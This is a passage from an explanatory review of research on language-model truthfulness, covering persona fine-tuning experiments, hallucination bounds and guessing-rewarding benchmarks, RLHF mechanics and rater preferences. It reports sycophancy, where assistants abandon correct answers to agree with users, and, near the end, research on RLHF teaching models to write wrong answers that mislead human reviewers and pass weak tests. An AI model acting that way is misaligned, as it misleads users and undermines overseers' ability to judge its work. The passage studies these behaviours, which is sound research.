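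Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on other TruthfulQA questions that shared no facts with the first set. They repeated this with false answers and, as controls, with two ordinary question-answering sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on 164 TruthfulQA questions (automatic judge) | Same questions (human judges) | Truthful on 83 other misconception questions (human judges) |
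| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Fine-tuning on fewer than 200 questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four times as many. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning switched the model to a persona it already had, because so few examples could not have taught it the answers to unrelated questions.

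The last column weakens the case for a truthful persona. On misconceptions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised truthfulness by only about five percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten on each figure. As Joshi and colleagues note, "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so some of the large gain on that test may come from learning its format. Training on false answers, however, lowered truthfulness on both benchmarks. All these figures measure truthfulness, not accuracy.

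To control the training data completely, Joshi and colleagues built an arithmetic world with made-up operators. Each operator has two meanings, and the researchers chose at random which one to call true. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and its false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1. Each equation begins with a symbol for the "agent" that wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents use the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. In the other version, every agent is right about some operators and wrong about others, so no group is reliable.

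The researchers then introduced new agents, whose equations the model saw for three operators but not a fourth. When the data contained a group of truthful agents, the model gave the true answer on the fourth operator for a new agent that had been truthful on the other three, and the false answer for a new agent that had not been. Without such a group, its answers followed no clear pattern. It even gave false answers for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in the training data had been wrong about the fourth operator.

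Because the true meaning was chosen at random, truth itself did not help the model make predictions. The model learned that the agents fell into two groups, and it predicted one group's errors as readily as the other's correct answers. Ravfogel and colleagues' network did not need such a marker of who was writing, because it could compare the first statement with what it had memorized, but it also adjusted its prediction to fit the source.

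### Why a truth signal need not decide the answer

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the arithmetic model computes only the answer that fits the agent. They trained one probe to read the true answer from the hidden state just before the model answers, and another to read the false one. The first probe was 92% to 100% accurate and the second 79% to 96%, whichever agent had written the equation. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The model therefore seems to compute both answers and then output one depending on the agent.

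A network may not output the true answer even when a probe can find it, because the false answer is the better prediction for an unreliable agent. In the paired-statement network, the truth signal affects the output, but after a falsehood it lowers the probability of the correct answer. A network can also contain information that its later layers hardly use. A probe is trained separately, so it doesn't show what the network does with the information. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work that documented three types of disagreement between probes and outputs.

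This helps explain how a modest amount of post-training could make a model much more truthful. If the model already computes the true answer, training only has to change which answer it selects. Training that rewarded false answers could use the same structure to make the model select those instead, as the fine-tuning experiment with Alpaca showed.

### Random errors and consistent errors

In the experiments so far, the context contained clues about whether a falsehood was coming. Krestnikov (2026) removed those clues in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The main training text contains 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so nothing in the problem indicates which will follow.

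One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In the random condition, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary error and ends in, say, 2x + 11. In the consistent condition, all wrong solutions to problems of this type use the same false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, which here gives 2x + 5.

A model that only reproduced the frequencies would give half its probability to the correct answer and half to the wrong answers combined. Krestnikov added up the probabilities of the correct answer and of every wrong answer the error program could produce, then measured the correct answer's share. In a model with 86 million parameters, this share was 59.0% against random errors. Against the consistent false rule, it was between 43.5% and 48.8% across model sizes. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since a string with fewer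 tokens tends to get a higher probability. The models thus showed a modest preference for correct answers over random errors, but no preference for them over errors that followed a consistent rule.

The usual pairwise test gives a much more favorable result, 87.4% for the same 86-million-parameter model. It counts how often the correct answer gets more probability than one wrong answer, which overstates the model's preference for correct answers. If an error can take nine equally likely forms, a model with no preference splits its probability evenly between the correct answer (0.50) and the errors as a group (about 0.056 each). The correct answer then gets more probability in every comparison.

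The first version of Krestnikov's paper used such comparisons to argue that models favour truth because a correct system of rules is easier to compress. If so, the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. When one experiment increased the number of competing false rules from two to ten, pairwise accuracy rose from 79% to 90%, as predicted, but the correct answer's share of the total probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The current version withdraws the claim and treats compression as a motivation for the study, not a mechanism it has measured. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its remaining results need independent replication.

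Krestnikov then trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on a related set of problems and tested them on new ones. The correct answer's share against random errors was between 54.5% and 56.8%, with no sign of growth as the models got larger. Its share against errors that followed one consistent rule was between 49.3% and 50.7%.

In a third type of error, the problem determined the wrong answer. The last digit of one of the numbers selected an offset from a fixed table of ten, so the answer might be 7 too high whenever that number ended in 3. The correct answer's share, measured against the same set of possible wrong answers as before, fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The share stayed above 50% when the offset depended on all the numbers in a way the models failed to learn. The correct answer therefore did worse when the model could predict the form of the error.

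When compared with the predictable falsehood alone, the correct answer still held between 64% and 72% of the probability, so this result does not show that the models preferred the falsehood. The correct answer's low share of the total may reflect lower confidence in it, but Krestnikov's saved results cannot be used to distinguish this from a shift towards the false system. The pattern for consistent errors also has an unexplained exception. In a separate series of models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against a different single-rule corruption was between 55.6% and 63.0%.

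Frequency had a much larger effect than any preference for truth. A 3.5-million-parameter model gave the false solution more probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors did less damage than a consistent false rule. With four different random errors for each correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36% of the probability. Matching the frequencies would have given it 20%.

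The scattering of errors that makes the pairwise test misleading also helps a model give correct answers. A model that outputs its most probable answer can be right even when the correct answer has less than half the probability, because the errors split the rest. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems when generating their own answers, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the consistent rule. This benefits a developer who cares only about accuracy, whether or not the model has any preference for truth.

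### From artificial text to the web

The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are consistent errors in Krestnikov's sense, since many people repeat the same false answer. These results suggest that training on prediction alone would not remove them, but would reduce mistakes that differ from one writer to the next. This fits the finding that GPT-3 did better when questions were reworded so that they no longer touched on a misconception.

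These experiments show that training on prediction can produce a truth signal without labels, but that it doesn't always favour truth. They can't be used to predict how often a commercial model will be right, because that depends on properties of the training text that the researchers set by hand in their experiments. Ravfogel and colleagues used an artificial world with one type of relation and drew its errors uniformly, while real errors are usually plausible. Krestnikov's largest models were trained on less than half of a narrow mathematical text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production models.

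The web differs from these texts in ways that could help or hurt accuracy. It offers many clues to a writer's reliability, which would help a model distinguish an atlas from a careless forum post. Its facts also constrain one another, so a false claim about a city's location conflicts with maps, timetables and travel reports. Krestnikov tested a similar constraint by adding checks between problems to the text with consistent errors. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the 86-million-parameter model, but Krestnikov did not measure the correct answer's share of the total probability. In another test, models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs showed no preference for the originals when the false versions replaced names consistently throughout.

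## Birthdays and SimpleQA: why models guess and why tests reward it

Falsehoods in the training text can't explain every false answer. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai was born in the autumn, so all three were wrong. There is no popular myth about his birthday for a model to repeat, and the three answers didn't agree.

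Kalai, one of the researchers, works at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained only to predict text will invent facts of this kind even if all its training text is true. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. Both versions also argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, so the problem survives later training. The paper therefore bears mostly on the third of the four questions, whether a model abstains when it lacks the information.

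### Judging a text and writing one

The proof compares generating a valid text with recognising one. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge of validity by accepting every text to which the model gives a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues show that a model which makes a poor judge must also generate many errors. Their first theorem uses these quantities:

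- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors. Together they make up all plausible texts, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from. It gives errors a probability of zero.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution over texts, and err is the total probability it gives to E. This is the chance that a text the model generates is an error.
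- err_iiv is the share of mistakes the model makes as a judge ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the texts it judges come from p, and the other half are random draws from E. It accepts a text x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference, ignoring the sign, between the total probability that p̂ gives to the accepted texts and the total that p gives them.

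For any model, and any training distribution without errors,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The judge can accept an error or reject a valid text. If it accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts with a total probability of 20% under p. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its probability to the texts the judge rejects. Little of this can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so most of it goes to errors.

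A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Take 1,000 people and 365 possible birthdays, which makes 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. Each person is equally likely to come up, but the training set happens to leave out 200 of them. A model learns the other 800 birthdays and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the missing people. Each of these gets a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model and the training distribution both give the accepted statements 80%, so δ is zero. The theorem then puts the error rate at no less than

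2 × 10% − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 19.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

### Facts that appear once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often facts missing from a real training set will come up, even though nobody can list those facts. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. Kalai and colleagues call the share of one-time mentions the singleton rate. They show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

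The singleton rate matters because it indicates how many questions will concern facts the model has never seen. The model does not have to make errors on the facts that appeared once, because it can memorise them.

The full bound has correction terms. With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E_c| for the number of wrong answers to a question c, it is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

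and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term can be large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while 100 million guarantee 18%. The popular form of the result, at least 20%, is therefore an approximation for very large training sets. It can't be much too low, however, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to sr.

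Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier bound of this kind in 2024, but it didn't cover questions or abstentions. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Miao and Kearns empirically examined the link between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration. Kalai and colleagues cite the paper as largely corroborating that link.

The bound explains some errors better than others. Most capital cities appear many times in any large text, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate for them. Models do in fact rarely get them wrong. The bound doesn't explain as well why models often invent references to books and articles. A publication usually appears in several places, such as publishers' pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network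 stores titles less reliably than a database does.

They prove a separate bound for errors caused by a model's limits. Their example is the trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of …" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The last two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model gives "her mind" the same probability in each and is wrong at least half the time on average. More training text wouldn't help, but using a model that also takes the first word into account would.

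### How abstention escapes the bound

Some of the assumptions make the bound conservative. Real training text contains errors, and people ask chatbots questions that differ from those in it. Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. They also assume that each fact can be written in only one way, and expect more errors if there are several.

The bound also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, so nothing the model knows helps it work out a missing one. This is nearly true of birthdays, but it could make the bound too pessimistic for other facts, which a model can often infer. For example, it might infer a footballer's nationality from his parents' names and his first club. The singleton rate is a poor guide to errors on facts like these.

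The most important assumption is that δ is small, which pretraining tends to ensure. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down or up by one factor would reduce its loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the loss as that factor changes, so δ should be near zero once training has reached a minimum.

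A model can avoid the bound by giving up this match. Suppose the model in the 1,000-person example answers "I don't know" about the 200 missing people. It makes no false statements, but it gives 20% of its probability to abstentions, which the training text doesn't contain, so δ is 20% and the theorem guarantees nothing. Prediction alone would not produce this model, because the model gives almost no probability to 200 birthdays that appear in the wider body of text, and its loss on them would be very high.

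The bound allows for abstentions in the training text. Adding them doesn't remove the problem, because a model that matches its training text abstains where the writers did. Evans and colleagues saw this problem in GPT-3's invented supermarket.

The theorem's notion of calibration is not the everyday one. It compares the model's output with the distribution of text, and it is so weak that a model which gives every plausible text the same probability passes with δ equal to zero. Kalai and colleagues write that a model after post-training should be poorly calibrated in this sense, since it should not hallucinate. The confidences it states could still match how often it is right. (Training on human preferences can damage that kind of calibration too.)

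OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. It adds that abstaining may be easier for a small model than for a large one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely each of its answers is to be right.

### Why tests reward guessing

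Post-training has reduced hallucinations considerably but has not eliminated them. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None responded with "I don't know" or a request for context.

Their explanation is that developers choose models, training data and methods by their test scores, and that most tests count only correct answers. On those tests, abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains.

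Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that it gave very little. WildBench has a language model mark replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors may get 5 or 6. Another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but a model with no calibration error can still get every answer wrong.

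An accuracy score is truth-directed, but it doesn't reward caution. The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model that is right with probability q expects to score

q − L(1 − q)

by answering. This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
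| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift, which could be dangerous. In its published rules for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much better each is than the next.

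### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI uses it to compare an older model, o4-mini, with a newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the scores are calculated from them.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
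| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstains | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two percentage points, although it makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error reverses the order. But the newer model is not cautious enough either. With a penalty of 1 point per error, both models score below zero, which is what a program that always printed "I don't know" would score.

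Kalai and colleagues later ran the same comparison themselves, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini, and got somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions, wrong on 20.8% and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. They then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

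These figures also indicate how well GPT-5-mini had chosen when to abstain. Without the instruction, 43% of the answers it gave were right. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions, and the share of all questions it got right rose by about six percentage points, so only about one in ten of the additional answers was right. The model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. It had a useful signal about what it knew, and the instruction changed whether it used that signal.

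### A consistency check on four models

If accuracy scores discourage caution, a method that reduces errors by abstaining should do worse on them and better on a score that penalizes wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used a consistency check in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

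They ran the test with the original questions and again with the scoring rule added to each question. The table gives the average score per question before the check (left of the arrow) and after it (right).

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
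| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check reduced it for every model. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while the score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Subtracting the penalized score from accuracy gives the error rate, which fell from 44% to 14%. The check removed 30 errors per 100 questions but also 7 correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

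When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score, including accuracy. But accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, and the instructions in that case forbid abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that asks the model to pick the better of its two answers. The accuracy gains of one or two points come from the second attempt and don't show that a method that abstains can raise accuracy.

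Stating the rule had a large effect even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as it did with the check alone. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question told it to guess, so caution partly explains its low accuracy on the plain questions. A ranking by accuracy on plain questions therefore reflects both what the models know and how willing they are to guess.

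The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero unless they used the check. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct.

Neither the check nor the stated rule uses a reference answer, and neither changes the model's parameters. GPT-5 could therefore avoid a large share of its errors on these questions without further training aimed at truth. But all four models had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show what a purely predictive model would do. The check also catches only errors that change between attempts, such as a guessed birthday, so a model that repeats the same myth both times would pass.

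### What the scoring argument leaves open

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment stylised. They used default settings, did no tuning and didn't adjust for cost, so the figures don't rank the four models fairly. They also acknowledge that plain questions are more realistic, because users rarely say how confident an answer should be. In ordinary use the model would have to work out the stakes, and an experiment that states the rule doesn't test this. Their categories of right, wrong and abstaining also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1837", which may be the most useful reply in many conversations.

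The experiment shows which method a given score would favour, but not that accuracy scores cause models to guess. Showing that would require evidence about how developers make decisions, or a comparison of two models developed under different scores. OpenAI's example suggests that developers can resist the pressure to maximise accuracy, since the company released a newer model that abstained on half of SimpleQA and was slightly less accurate than its predecessor. Developers can also reward abstaining during training, as in TruthRL.

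Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. They argue that one good test of caution has little influence while most other tests penalise caution. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence on how many benchmarks would have to change.

### Knowledge and abstention in late 2026

A test that reports both properties shows how far they have diverged in newer models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company removed the questions that models had come to answer too easily and replaced the set with a harder one of 3,000. The models answer without tools such as web search, and another model grades each answer as correct,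 incorrect, partial or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a hallucination rate defined as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. On the SimpleQA figures above, it would be 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. The page also gives a net score between −100 and 100, which adds points for correct answers and deducts points for incorrect ones, with no reward or penalty for abstentions.

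On 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Artificial Analysis gives two of the four measures below for each model. The other two can be calculated if the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
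| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered about nine more questions in every hundred correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more incorrectly. It would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below roughly 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon would still score above zero with a penalty of 9, which none of the four models managed on SimpleQA in February without the consistency check, though the two tests have different questions. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It was not among the top three for net score, which implies that its accuracy was no more than about 48%.

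No model was in the top three for both accuracy and hallucination rate. The same was true on the older set of questions in April and September 2026. In September, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. That fits OpenAI's remark about Māori, since a model can keep this rate low by declining to answer almost every question.

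The companies that lead on accuracy and on low hallucination rates have also changed. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy, with Grok 4 the most accurate model. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a later Grok model as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, and by November a Claude model was the most accurate. Because a company's strengths can change this much within a year, how often a model abstains probably depends a good deal on how its developer trains and configures it, not only on its knowledge. Artificial Analysis's results can't separate these causes, since the models differ in size, training data and much else.

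Artificial Analysis has partly done what Kalai and colleagues asked for by including abstention in its main ranking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Because of how the hallucination rate is defined, a model can lose points by learning more correct answers. Suppose Claude Fable 5.1 learned the correct answer to every question on which it now abstains or gives a partial answer, and kept making the same errors. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 78%, and its error rate would stay at 22%. But every remaining failure would be a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, and the test's contribution to its index score would fall from about 8.4 points to 7.8.

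## Training on human preferences: what raters reward

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have answer keys, but many chatbot requests, such as those for a summary or a letter, have no reference answer. Developers can still use RLHF on these requests because it needs only people's choices between answers.

### From comparisons to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The fine-tuned model then produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked each set from best to worst.

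Each ranking yields a set of comparisons between two answers. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a network with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs a single number, r. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

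Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Training on this loss raises the reward for answers that raters chose and lowers it for answers they rejected. The loss has no term for whether an answer is true.

In the last step, the model writes answers to a further set of prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase

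r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, which helps to stop it drifting towards odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. If training reached the best possible result, the probability of each answer would be proportional to

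π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

When β is small, a slight lead in reward therefore becomes a large lead in probability.

A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the two methods are mathematically connected, so DPO also depends on what raters choose.

### How a fluent wrong answer wins

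Suppose someone asks when a bridge in a small town opened. Answer A is "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain", which is correct. Answer B gives an exact date in 1928 and adds that construction took three years, which is wrong. Raters who look up the date pick A 95% of the time. Raters who don't look it up pick B 70% of the time, because it sounds better informed. If a share c of the raters check, the share who pick B is

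0.05c + 0.70(1 − c).

The table shows the results if the model starts by giving both answers the same probability, β is 0.2 and training reaches the optimum.

| Raters who check | Raters who pick B | Reward of B minus reward of A | Probability of B after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 63.5% | 0.55 | 94% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 0.02 | 52% |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 | 7% |

Most raters prefer the wrong answer if fewer than about 31% of them check. Training amplifies the majority's preference, so if 63.5% of raters prefer the wrong answer, the model has a 94% chance of giving it. If half the raters check, training nearly eliminates the wrong answer.

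A real reward model won't be trained on many comparisons about one bridge, so it has to generalise from features such as exact dates and a confident tone. These features are the same whether or not a rater checked the date. The reward model may also have learned the opening date in pretraining, and could then use whether an answer gives the correct date as another feature.

Some evidence suggests that raters favour confident answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people preferred more assertive outputs, and that assertiveness also distorted their judgements of how many errors an output contained. Their overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual ones.

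### The early gains from InstructGPT

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article.

They also tested the models on TruthfulQA. These are their results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with other language models trained to judge the answers:

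| Model | True | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model more truthful but barely more accurate, because most of the additional true answers were uninformative. RLHF then raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. The size of this gain deserves some caution, because Ouyang and colleagues call it a doubling in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results. The smallest InstructGPT model also gave slightly fewer true answers than GPT-3 at the same size.

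The gain is surprising because OpenAI's contractors treated helpfulness as more important than truthfulness when they labelled the training data. OpenAI reversed this order only in the final evaluations. The gain may have occurred because raters could often spot these errors. A person comparing two summaries can check them against the article, and many educated people know that a broken mirror doesn't bring bad luck.

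RLHF can make a model please raters more while doing worse on a test with reference answers. On SQuADv2, a reading test, the largest model's score fell from 64 to 58 after supervised fine-tuning and to 44 after RLHF. Mixing in pretraining text brought it back to 60.

Some of InstructGPT's mistakes reflected its raters' instructions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged so much because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model seems to have learned to favor a cautious tone without learning when caution was appropriate. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and added that there was no hard evidence for them.

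### Answers that agree with the user

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with the user, which can lead to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 almost always apologised for a mistake it had not made.

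Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, and estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

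The researchers tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and one reply agreed with it while another corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary replies, because the researchers had selected each agreeable reply from 4,096 candidates using a similar reward model.

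Crowd-workers without internet access also compared the agreeable replies with the explained corrections. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, probably because they couldn't tell which of two well-written arguments was right. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, since the workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves.

It is less clear how much sycophancy RLHF creates. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but that the model was already sycophantic before that stage began. In another test, picking the answers that the reward model scored highest reduced two forms of sycophancy.

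*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version sometimes did. When the user named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Some of the 13 versions were saved after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, so raters' comparisons are probably not the only cause.

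### When RLHF makes errors harder to spot

Even if raters try to reward only correct answers, RLHF can teach a model to write wrong answers that look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. Both tasks had known correct results, so the researchers could measure accuracy separately from people's opinion of it.

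They trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other predicted users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For programming, they imitated a hurried human reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether outputs from before and after RLHF were correct. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students ten for each program.

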